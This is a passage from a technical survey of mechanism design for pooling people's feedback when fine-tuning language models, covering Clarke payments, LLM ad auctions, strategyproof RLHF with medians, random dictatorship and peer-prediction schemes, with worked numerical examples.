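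As the number of candidates grows, the probabilities approach those of the best fine-tuned model for the advertisers' combined values. Soumalias and colleagues reject ordinary VCG payments because these require the exact optimum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute, and using an approximate optimum can remove the incentive to be honest. Their payment rule keeps honesty a dominant strategy for any number of candidates. This is possible because the weights give the exact optimum over the candidates the platform has already drawn, and truthful payments need only an exact optimum over a set that the reports don't affect.

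Unlike Sun and colleagues' method, this one doesn't guarantee that an advertiser will be at least as well off as if it had stayed out. The advertiser pays for better odds of a reply it values, but may not get one. Soumalias and colleagues consider a guarantee for every reply unattainable in their setting, but in their experiments advertisers gained on average by taking part. Advertisers also write their own descriptions, which influence the candidates. The descriptions have to be accurate and easy to check, but advertisers may still optimise them, as website owners do for search engines.

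In an earlier proposal, from 2023, Paul Duetting, Vahab Mirrokni and colleagues suggested that advertisers with their own language models bid and pay for influence over each token, which is a word or part of a word. A higher bid moves the token's probabilities towards the ones the advertiser prefers. Soumalias and colleagues object that an advertiser's spending grows with the length of the reply, and that an advertiser may pay for most of a favourable sentence before the word "not" reverses its meaning. They also point out that a better distribution for each token doesn't guarantee a better complete reply. The most important objection for honesty is that the auction takes the advertisers' language models as given, so advertisers could easily manipulate it by submitting false ones.

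| Mechanism | What participants report | What the reports change | When participants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Scores for all responses, and group size | One shared model | Once per training |
| Park and colleagues | Probabilities for candidate answers | The combined opinion used in training | When they give feedback |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Values for the candidate replies | The reply to one user | For each reply |
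| Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues | A bid | The next token | For each token |

If departments share an assistant, charging them for each reply would avoid the additional training runs and let them change their preferences from day to day. But someone would have to evaluate every candidate reply to every question, whereas a fine-tuned model can answer millions of questions without further input from the departments.

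### Influence that follows wealth

Charging groups money requires an exchange rate between scores and dollars. Sun and colleagues assume that each member values a favourite response at exactly one unit of money. Real groups differ in how much they would pay, and a group can express its willingness to pay through the size it reports.

Suppose legal's single member would pay three dollars for each point of score, and sales' member would pay one. Legal does best by reporting a size of 3. The model then hedges 77 per cent of the time, as it would if legal had three members who would each pay one dollar. Sales' value falls from 0.70 to 0.54. Legal pays 0.36 for this influence, but the money goes to the provider, not to sales.

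This result is efficient in the sense that a dollar of value counts the same whoever holds it. But the legal department might pay more because it has a larger budget, not because the outcome matters more to it. The same rule could let a wealthy hospital outweigh several poor ones whose patients depend just as much on a shared medical assistant.

The provider could check the number of members and accept only that number as the group's size. This would limit the influence of wealth but bring back the incentive to exaggerate. With its size fixed at 1, legal would get 2.06 by reporting honestly and 2.15 by reporting a score of 0 for the blunt response, because the charge is now too low to deter a department that values each point at three dollars. A heavier penalty for drift would also reduce legal's influence, along with everyone else's. Doubling λ would lower the share of hedged responses from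 77 to 65 per cent.

Changing the objective is also difficult. A provider might want to maximise the value of the worst-off group, or the product of all the groups' values, which gives more weight to groups with little. The extended charge works only if the objective is a sum from which the provider can remove one group's value, and neither of these objectives is such a sum. Other payments might work for some such objectives, but Sun and colleagues note that the general test for whether they do is hard to apply.

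Soumalias and colleagues call their auction equitable because each advertiser's utility is proportional to its contribution to welfare. This is a reasonable aim for advertising, where it attracts the advertisers that value a reply most. It suits a public service less well, because it measures contributions by willingness to pay. Groups that can afford several accounts may gain even more influence for their money, because false identities can lower these charges just as they lower ordinary Clarke payments.

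### When language models take part

Overseers may let language models submit reports for them. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that VCG payments then fail because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. According to a theorem in the thesis, there is always some choice of prompts that lets at least one participant gain by misreporting.

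The proof starts with a participant that prefers plan A to plan B under its actual prompt but would prefer B under another. It then gives a case in which the participant gains by reporting the values it would have had under the other prompt. But the proof reverses the sign of the Clarke payment, so participants receive money for the harm they do to others.

Suppose a language model represents a department that values A at 3 and B at 1, and the other participants together value A at 5 and B at 0. If the model reports honestly, A wins, it pays nothing and its utility is 3. Under another prompt, it would value A at 1 and B at 8. If it reports those values instead of its true ones, B wins by 8 to 6. The correct charge is the 5 that the others lose, which leaves the model with 1 − 5 = −4. If the sign of the charge is reversed, the model receives 5 and ends with 6, so lying appears better than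 honesty.

With the correct sign, the lie could be profitable only if the others gained more from the switch to B than the department lost. But then B would already have had the higher total, and the honest report would have led to B. The proof therefore doesn't refute the VCG theorem. Guo assumes that the participant knows its values under its actual prompt, and the theorem covers any values a participant might have.

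Prompts raise the question of whose values should count. Suppose the department values plan A at 3 and plan B at 1, but a careless or malicious prompt reverses its language model's preference, so that the model values A at 1 and B at 8. The model reports these values truthfully, and the department pays 5 for plan B, which is worth 1 to it. Judged by the department's values, welfare falls from 8 to 1. No payment rule can prevent this, because the mechanism never receives the department's values. If the department writes the prompt itself, however, it is in effect choosing the report, so it does best with a prompt that conveys its true values.

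Guo also reports that, in a set of strategic games, four models from 2023 and 2024 failed to choose the best available move in 11 to 19 per cent of cases, even when they had to look only two steps ahead. The estimated probability that changing the prompt would reverse a preference was much lower, between 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. These results suggest that poor reasoning was a greater problem for these models than changeable preferences, though newer models may do better.

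As a remedy, Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which the worst result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best result of a dishonest one. The charge for fine-tuning doesn't meet this standard. Legal gets 0.656 if it is honest and sales disagrees with it, but 0.81 if it exaggerates and sales agrees. To see that honesty is best, legal has to compare being honest with exaggerating while holding sales' report fixed. A language model that fails to make this comparison may exaggerate even though it loses by doing so.

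## From 2023: honest feedback without payment, and its cost

Charging overseers for influence works only if they can pay. A hospital or a sales department can, but many people shape a model only by comparing pairs of answers, and few of them would pay to do so. From 2023 onwards, researchers studied how these people can gain by mislabelling when there are no payments, and whether combining their labels differently could keep them honest.

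### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what a developer learns by fitting one reward model to comparisons from people who want different things. Suppose person z values answer a at u(a, z). The reward model then ranks the answers by

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where the average runs over all the people. If g_z(x) were simply x, this would be the average value, and the top answer would be efficient. Instead, g_z(x) is the share of possible answers that person z values at less than x. This makes the ranking a Borda count, which ignores the margin by which one answer beats another. If a person's values roughly follow a bell curve, this share changes little at either end, so very strong likes and dislikes lose much of their weight.

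Their example involves Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Preference learning gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a lot about being told of the grants. Suppose, for illustration, that two students in ten value an answer that mentions the grants at 10 more than a shorter answer, while the other eight value the shorter answer at 1 more. Mentioning the grants is efficient, because the two students gain 20 in total from it and the other eight lose 8. But if each student marks the answer she prefers, the shorter one wins 80 per cent of the comparisons and scores 1.4 points higher in the reward model.

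Labellers can also manipulate a Borda count using an answer that nobody wants. Suppose the legal, support and sales departments each compare four answers, and an answer gets one point from a department for each answer it beats.

| Report | Hedged | Balanced | Blunt | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (honest) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Support | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sales | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
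| Legal (false) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New total | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The balanced answer wins if everyone is honest. If legal ranks it below the off-topic answer, legal's favourite, the hedged answer, wins instead. The other departments can misreport in the same way. If all three put the off-topic answer second, it gets 6 points and can win, although everyone likes it least.

### Exaggeration without a best report

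A labeller can also exaggerate how strongly she prefers an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual practice of pooling everyone's labels, which it calls anonymous RLHF. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a labeller always gains by scaling up her reported preferences further, so she has no best report.

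The proof starts from how the trained model chooses between two answers. On average, it gives people the same welfare as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and followed that labeller's reported probabilities. For example, if legal prefers a hedged answer to a blunt one by one point, its honest labels favour the hedged answer 73 per cent of the time. If two other labellers each supply as much data as legal and favour each answer half the time, the model hedges 58 per cent of the time. That figure rises to 63 per cent if legal labels as if its preference were two points, and to 65 per cent at three points. Further exaggeration moves it closer to two-thirds without reaching it.

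The result assumes that everyone's values are weighted sums of known features of the answers, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for whatever preferences a labeller chooses to report. Each question must come up as often in training as in use, and each labeller's share of the labels must be the same on every question. The model must also choose between answers with the fitted probabilities. With two answers, RLHF does this if λ is 1 and the initial model has no preference between them. Adding a penalty on large reward weights would shift the result.

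In practice, a labeller can come as close to the limit as her labels allow by always marking the answer she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if everyone does this, anonymous RLHF becomes strategyproof, because there is nothing left to exaggerate. Legal's trick with the off-topic answer would then backfire, because the model would sometimes choose that answer over the balanced one, even though legal prefers the balanced one. The trick works only when the developer then favours the answer with the highest overall score. But even honest labels of this kind no longer show how strongly anyone feels, as with the Pell Grants.

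### One labeller against four

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each compare n pairs of answers. The developer fixes the pairs in advance, but a labeller can label them as if she had different preferences. Her reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows her weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

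In the simplest example, two labellers, legal and sales, compare two answers on two features, here called caution and speed. The first answer scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on speed. Legal cares only about caution and sales only about speed, each with a weight of 1. With honest reports, the first answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If legal pretends to dislike speed, with a weight of −1, the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Legal's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and it loses nothing because it doesn't care about speed. Even if every set of weights were scaled to the same length, the second answer would still win by 0.53 to 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

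A single liar can do much more damage. Suppose five labellers are comparing two answers. The first scores 0.99 for usefulness. The second is useless, but it scores 0.1 for legal citations and almost 1 for repeating the company's slogan. Four labellers give usefulness a weight of 1, the fifth gives citations a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the slogan. Total welfare is therefore 3.96 with the first answer and 0.1 with the second. But if the method accepts weights of up to 4, the fifth labeller can claim to care only about the slogan, with a weight of 4. The second answer then appears to win by 3.98 to 3.96. The fifth labeller gains 0.1, while total welfare falls to 0.1.

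Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that one strategic labeller can eliminate almost all the welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. The lie works because the fifth labeller can put four times as much weight on the slogan as anyone else puts on usefulness. A common scale would prevent this lie, but not the one about speed.

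### The price of ruling out every lie

A developer could insist on a method under which no labeller can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best possible average reward is about 1 and such a method falls short of it by at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of labellers. It therefore achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare, or 20 per cent with five labellers. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the loss remains even if the developer knows every report exactly.

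The proof treats training as an election. Each answer has a feature of its own, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeller values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and all the others at almost 0. If the method always picks a single answer, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it either always picks the same labeller's favourite or can choose between only two answers.

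Suppose the method chooses the answer preferred by the first of five labellers. She values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other four value B at 1 and A at about 0. The method chooses A, for a total of about 1, although B would give 4.99 and she would lose only 0.01. If the method can instead choose between only two answers, all five labellers may share a first and second choice that are both outside that pair, and then everyone gets almost nothing.

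The argument is less secure for methods that randomise. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Gibbard's result for random voting rules, which they describe as covering only mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two answers. They then consider labellers who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. With five labellers, following one at random gives a total value of 1, while picking the shared second choice gives 4.95 if each labeller values it at 0.99.

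But Gibbard's result also allows other rules that depend on a single labeller. The developer could draw a labeller at random and toss a coin to choose between her two highest-ranked answers. Nobody could gain by lying, and the shared answer would come up half the time. This rule would achieve 60 per cent of the optimum in this case, rather than 20 per cent.

A different case closes this gap for rules that use only rankings. Suppose the shared answer is everyone's hundredth choice, each labeller has 99 favourites of her own, and she values all hundred at almost 1. A strategyproof rule that treats all answers alike can't give a lower place on her list a better chance than a higher one, or she would gain by swapping the answers in those places. If such a rule follows one labeller, it therefore chooses the shared answer with a probability of at most 1 per cent, which reduces the rule's result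 to about 21 per cent of the optimum.

But reward models also record how strongly people feel, and a randomised method could use this information. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has fully characterised the strategyproof lotteries for people who compare expected values. The 1/k limit therefore holds for methods that learn the reports exactly and choose one answer, but the published proof doesn't establish it for every randomised method.

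### A median in place of the mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming more about the available policies and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method replaces the mean with a median. Suppose three labellers put weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on caution. The mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.4. If the third labeller reports 2.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.87 but the median stays at 0.4.

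The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. The developer finds the weights that best explain each labeller's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are still plausible given the limited data.
3. The developer picks one set of weights from each labeller's confidence set and takes the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
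4. The developer scores each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. The developer trains the policy with the highest such score.

The first step requires the developer to know who gave each label, so the method can't use anonymous data. A labeller with several accounts would also count several times.

The method's guarantees depend on the *hyperrectangle assumption*, under which the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere within a range, regardless of the other features. If caution can vary from −1 to 1, the best policy sets it to 1 when the median weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A labeller has nothing to gain from lying if the median already has the sign she wants. If it has the opposite sign, exaggerating her own weight doesn't move it, and switching sides can only move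 it further away. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy when the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

Without the assumption, overseers can manipulate a median. Suppose the developer can make the assistant either cautious or quick but not both, and chooses the feature with the higher median weight. Legal's true weights are 0.9 for caution and 0.7 for speed. Support's are 0.3 and 0.4, and sales' are 0.5 and 0.9. The medians are 0.5 for caution and 0.7 for speed, so the developer chooses speed. If legal reports a weight of 0 for speed, the median for speed drops to 0.4 and the developer chooses caution instead. Legal gains 0.2, but total welfare falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Features of real answers often conflict too. For example, an answer can't easily be made both shorter and more detailed.

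### How strong the guarantees are

Estimation error brings back some incentive to lie. If a labeller likes a feature only slightly, her confidence set may include negative weights, and the method's caution may then work against her. She can protect herself by exaggerating how much she likes it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the most labeller i can gain from any lie is

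$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The factor κᵢ is smaller when her comparisons cover the full range of behaviour that any policy might produce. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training require the data to cover only the best policy. This one requires more because a lie could lead to almost any policy.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, but it is high when there are few comparisons. If a labeller's rewards range from −1 to 1, C includes a factor of about 5. In one dataset used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each person compares an average of 57 pairs of answers, described by 15 features. Even if κᵢ and the rest of C were 1 and we ignored the logarithm, the bound would be 2.6, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 0.5 for their data on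 kidney patients, which has 5 features and 480 comparisons per person.

The welfare guarantee has two parts. If all labellers are honest, the average loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the labellers' data cover the best policy. The first part is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as more labellers take part. The second comes from estimation error and grows with k, so doubling the number of labellers means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep it constant. The factor k remains even when all the labellers agree, although pooling their data would then make the estimates more accurate. Exaggeration that only protects the sign of a weight doesn't worsen the bound. Similar bounds apply to tasks with several steps.

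But the first part holds only for some populations. The proof relies on the median of many labellers' weights approaching the mean. This happens if the weights for every feature are spread symmetrically around their mean, but otherwise the median can stay far from the mean. In the Pell Grants example, two students in ten put a weight of 10 on mentioning the grants and the other eight put a weight of −1, so the mean is 1.2 and the median is −1. Asking a million students in the same proportions would leave the median at −1, and the method would still omit the grants.

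The median ignores how strongly a minority feels, which is the information that could justify overruling the majority. If three labellers report weights of −0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, using the mean leads to more caution and using the median leads to less. If the third labeller's true weight is 0.5, less caution is the better choice because the true total is negative. If the true weight is 0.9, following the median lowers the group's total welfare by 0.6, but the method can't distinguish this case from the first.

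A median also wastes expertise when the question has a correct answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Even when all the workers are honest, the median can't give full weight to the most accurate one, so its average error may never disappear, however long the work continues.

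### What honesty costs on real preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues support their method with proofs, not experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer some evidence on a different strategyproof method, the random dictatorship, which draws a participant at random and adopts her ideal policy. They show that a single trained model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes. They also prove that when every question has only two possible answers, it is strategyproof to settle each question by any vote in which extra support never hurts an option.

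If no values are negative, a random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the optimum, because each of the k labellers has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite answer, which she likes at least as much as the efficient one. If values can be negative, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. In their worst case, one person cares strongly about something that almost everyone else mildly opposes.

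To see how much welfare the method loses in practice, they fitted a set of weights to each participant's choices in four existing datasets. They then compared a random dictatorship with the policy that maximises total welfare, measuring welfare as the improvement over choosing at random. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

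| Choices between | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. For the 2,387 people in the data on language model answers, a limit of 1/k would be 0.04 per cent of the optimum, but the random dictatorship keeps 74 per cent, so the worst case is a poor guide to these datasets. The figure for the trolley problems is less certain, because the fitted weights correctly predicted only 60 per cent of the choices not used in the fit for a sample of 200 participants. The food data cover just 19 people. None of the participants had a reason to lie, so the comparison measures how much the method loses but doesn't test whether it keeps people honest.

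### With and without payment

Kleine Buening and colleagues reject payment rules because they are "often impractical in real-world applications". Where such rules are practical, they can recover a great deal of welfare. In the case where the method obeyed the first of five labellers, a Clarke charge would lead to answer B, with welfare of 4.99 instead of 1. Nobody would pay anything, since B would still win if any one of the five were left out. The prospect of a charge would be enough to deter lies that change the result.

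The ten students show the same contrast. The table gives the total value to the students under several rules, assuming the developer adopts the answer each rule favours.

| Rule | Answer | Total value | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Shorter | 8 | None |
| Median weight | Shorter | 8 | None |
| Random dictatorship | Mentions grants 20% of the time | 10.4 on average | None |
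| Clarke charge | Mentions grants | 20 | 0 |

The last row assumes the low-income students would each pay 10 to hear about the grants. If they could afford only 2, the shorter answer would win by 8 to 4, and the charge would do no better than the median.

Another problem with the charge for fine-tuning is that it needs an extra training run for each participant. For the 2,387 people who compared language model answers, the developer would have to do 2,388 runs and bill each person. A median or a random dictatorship is much easier to use with groups like this, and the data suggest that the loss can be moderate when people broadly agree.

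Three departments that already pay for a shared assistant have more to gain from a charge than a large group that mostly agrees. Without payments, a strategyproof method that settles on one answer might achieve only a third of the possible welfare, and the departments' opposing aims make a larger loss more likely. With so few labellers, the median may also be far from the mean, even if the wider population is symmetric. The developer would need only four training runs and could add the charges to an existing bill.

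## Feedback as evidence and feedback given repeatedly

When a support employee marks one answer as better than another, she may be expressing what she wants from the assistant or judging whether the answer gets the law right. A Clarke charge suits the first kind of feedback because it assumes that she knows what each outcome is worth to her and that nobody else's information would change her mind. The charge also relies on a single report from each overseer, whereas developers often collect feedback week after week.

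### Preference and evidence

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rating can play. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer can overrule any rating it disagrees with. Under the evidence model, ratings help establish a fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer agrees to it.

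The role affects how a developer should choose raters, check their work and combine their ratings.

| Role of the ratings | Suitable raters | Useful check | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | The developer's own labels | Noise, which a majority vote can remove |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | Often noise, as above |
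| Evidence of public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Not agreement, since opinions differ | Information to keep, as percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Not agreement | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

If three raters independently judge a fact and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if a lawyer and two salespeople want different things from the assistant, a majority vote gives the salespeople what they want without correcting any error. An overseer who pays a Clarke charge is closest to the authority model, because her report counts whether or not anyone else would consider it correct.

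Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate questions and treating each according to its role. For a shared assistant, the developer could ask lawyers whether an answer states the law correctly and ask every department how much hedging it wants.

### When one overseer's information changes another's value

Suppose support values the cautious style at v, an amount between 0 and 4 that only support knows. Support also reads customers' complaints, which show whether hedged answers drive customers away. The fast style is worth 1 to sales if hedging is harmless and 3 if it is harmful. Nobody places any other value on either style, and the complaints don't affect v. The cautious style is therefore efficient when v exceeds 1 if hedging is harmless, or 3 if it is harmful.

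Under a Clarke charge, support would pay 1 or 3 for the cautious style, depending on what it reports about the complaints. If support values that style at v = 2 and hedging is harmful, it can report that hedging is harmless and pay 1 instead of 3. The company then loses 1, because the fast style would have been worth 3.

No other payment rule can fix this. Support will always report whichever finding gives it better terms, so it will be honest only if both findings leave it equally well off at every v. The fast style wins under either finding when v is close to 0, and the cautious style wins under either when v is close to 4, so support's payment for each style, and so the difference between them, must be the same under both findings. But efficiency requires the cautious style to cost support 1 more than the fast one after one finding and 3 more after the other.

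Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that this problem is general. If an overseer's information about an outcome has one part that affects her own value and another that affects only other people's, no efficient mechanism can make honesty best even on average, provided the information sometimes matters to the decision. The result holds even with unlimited subsidies and no requirement that participation be voluntary, so a subsidy doesn't help here, though it can overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility.

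Their main theorem covers a case that looks easier, in which an overseer has one piece of information about each outcome, and that information affects both her own value for the outcome and everyone else's. Suppose legal tests two drafts of the assistant, A and B, and privately gives each a quality score equal to its own value for that draft. Sales values draft A at the same score but has no use for draft B. If the scores for A and B are 4 and 7, A is efficient because its total value is 8 and B's is 7, but legal will accept A only if it is paid at least 3 more for A than for B. If the scores are 1 and 3, B is efficient, with a total value of 3 against 2 for A, but the same payment would make legal choose A.

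For any two outcomes A and B, efficiency and honesty are compatible in their model only if

$$\frac{\text{effect of the A score on legal's value}}{\text{effect of the B score on legal's value}} = \frac{\text{effect of the A score on total value}}{\text{effect of the B score on total value}}$$

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The two sides are equal if values are private, or if legal's information about each outcome affects everyone's value in the same way. Otherwise, as Jehiel and Moldovanu show, they are equal only by coincidence.

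An overseer with one piece of information is easier to handle. Suppose legal privately knows a risk score s between 0 and 10. The cautious style is worth s to legal and s/2 to sales, and the fast style is worth 6 to support, so caution is efficient when s exceeds 4. Under the ordinary Clarke charge, legal would pay 6 minus half its reported score. With a true score of 3, it could report 10 and pay only 1. A fixed price of 4 removes the incentive to exaggerate, because legal then wants the cautious style exactly when it is efficient. But if a higher score reduced the cautious style's value to sales by more than it raised the value to legal, legal would want caution when the company should avoid it, and no payment would work.

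These theorems rule out full efficiency, but the loss can be small. In the example with the complaints, if harmful hedging raised sales' value for the fast style only from 1 to 1.1, ignoring the complaints would lose at most 0.1 in value. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) considers overseers who are "informationally small", which means roughly that one person's information adds little once the others have reported theirs. Small changes to the VCG payments then restore honesty. Fifty support employees who read similar complaints fit this condition, but a lawyer who alone knows about a pending lawsuit does not.

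### Settling payments after the results are known

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) avoids the impossibility by delaying the payments. The overseers report what they know, the developer chooses an outcome, and each overseer then finds out what the outcome is worth to her. The overseers report these values too before any payments are made.

In the complaints example, the company could pay support whatever value sales reports after using the chosen style. If v is 2 and hedging is harmful, an honest report leads to the fast style and a payment of 3 to support. If support lies and says hedging is harmless, it gets the cautious style, worth 2, and no payment. If hedging is in fact harmless, support gets 2 by being honest and 1 by lying. This is a Groves payment based on actual values instead of predicted ones, so support can no longer profit by misleading the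 developer about what sales will gain.

The later report is the weak point. Sales' report affects only support's payment, so sales has no reason to lie but also no reason to take care. If support offered sales a small share of its payment, sales would gain by reporting 10 instead of 3. The method also requires the overseers to learn their values before they settle the payments. A sales team may know after a month, while a legal team may wait years to learn whether an answer led to a lawsuit.

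Another problem is that people may not want to take part. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example of trade between two people in which the two-stage Groves payments lead to honest reports and an efficient outcome but never guarantee that both want to take part.

### Paying for judgements that nobody can check

Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility theorems assume that one overseer's information is statistically independent of another's. But two overseers who judge the same answer usually have related impressions, and peer prediction uses this relationship to reward honesty. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser developed the method in 2005.

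Suppose answers are good half the time and each rater's impression is right with probability 0.8, independently of other raters' mistakes. After a good impression, a rater expects a colleague to have one too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a bad impression, the probability that the colleague has a good one is 0.32. The platform uses the rater's report to forecast the colleague's report, then pays her according to the accuracy of the forecast:

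$$1-(x-q)^2$$

Here q is the forecast probability that the colleague reports "good", and x is 1 if the colleague does so and 0 otherwise. If the colleague is honest, a rater with a good impression earns 0.782 on average by reporting "good" and 0.653 by falsely reporting "bad". The false report lowers her average payment by the squared difference between the resulting forecast and her actual belief, (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.130.

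Honesty is only one equilibrium, however. If both raters always report "good", each earns 0.898 without reading the answer.

In this symmetrical example, the formula pays more for agreement than for disagreement. A plain agreement bonus would fail if 90 per cent of answers were good, because a rater with a bad impression would still expect an honest colleague to report "good" 62 per cent of the time, so she would report "good" too. The quadratic score, with forecasts of 0.78 after "good" and 0.62 after "bad", still gives her a higher expected score for reporting honestly (0.763) than for reporting "good" (0.735). But the platform has to know how common good answers are and how reliable the raters are.

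The payment must also cover the effort of reading. In the original example, a careful rater agrees with a careful colleague 68 per cent of the time, and someone who guesses agrees 50 per cent of the time. If careful reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, the agreement bonus must be at least $2.78 to make it worthwhile. At that bonus, a careful rater earns $1.89 on average. The platform pays $1.39 more than the rater's time is worth because it also rewards lucky guesses and cannot fine raters for disagreeing.

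Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the platform to know the probabilities. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share giving that answer}}{\text{typical predicted share}}\right)$$

where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. She also earns a separate score for accurate predictions. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people expected. A rater who finds an answer good takes her own impression as evidence that others will too, so she expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common that view is. With many honest raters in the original example, a good impression earns 0.13 on average if she reports it and −0.43 if she reverses it.

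A minority view can therefore score well. If 30 per cent of raters give an answer and the typical prediction was 20 per cent, that answer earns 0.41, while the majority answer earns −0.13. But the raters must start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and there must be enough raters that one report barely changes the averages.

### Later fixes and their limits

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way to discourage raters from always giving the same answer. A platform can pay two raters for agreeing about the same item and subtract their rate of agreement across different items. In the original example, honest raters agree 68 per cent of the time on the same item and 50 per cent across different items, so they earn 0.18. Raters who always report "good" agree 100 per cent of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

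*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes several further improvements. In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues designed a mechanism whose honest equilibrium pays raters at least as much as any other equilibrium. Yuqing Kong's 2024 method makes honesty a dominant strategy over several tasks without knowing the raters' beliefs in advance. Raters could still all swap "good" and "bad" without losing anything, and Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proved in 2019 that no method that lacks this knowledge can rule that out.

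A swap preserves the information, and a few answers of known quality would reveal the swap. Raters could do more harm by agreeing on an easy but irrelevant feature. If half the answers are long and two raters mark only the long ones as good, they always agree about the same item and agree half the time across different items. They would earn 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, compared with 0.18 for judging honestly.

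Han and colleagues let the platform learn the necessary probabilities over T tasks. It estimates how the reports of N raters relate to one another, sets payments that make honesty the best strategy under every distribution still consistent with the data, and lowers these payments as the estimates improve. With high probability, raters stay honest throughout. The total extra cost, compared with a platform that knew the probabilities from the start, grows in proportion to N√T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. The extra cost per task roughly halves when the number of tasks quadruples.

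The proof assumes that raters care only about their pay for the current task. A rater who expects to stay for months might distort early reports to keep later payments high. The proof also assumes that the joint distribution of ratings never changes, which is doubtful when each round of training changes the answers raters see.

Peer prediction also fails to reward honesty from raters who know they are in the minority. Suppose a lawyer prefers a hedged answer but knows that her colleague, a salesperson, will choose the blunt one with probability 0.9. If the platform uses forecasts of 0.68 and 0.32, based on a common pool of raters, she earns 0.862 on average by marking the blunt answer and 0.574 by marking the one she prefers. Her own preference tells her nothing new about what the salesperson will do, so the payment no longer gives her a reason to be honest. The platform would need to use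 separate forecasts for each profession or ask about shared facts instead of tastes.

Careless raters pose a simpler problem, which a platform can sometimes handle without payments. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users answers from two models, one usually better than the other. If people who pay attention prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability

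$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

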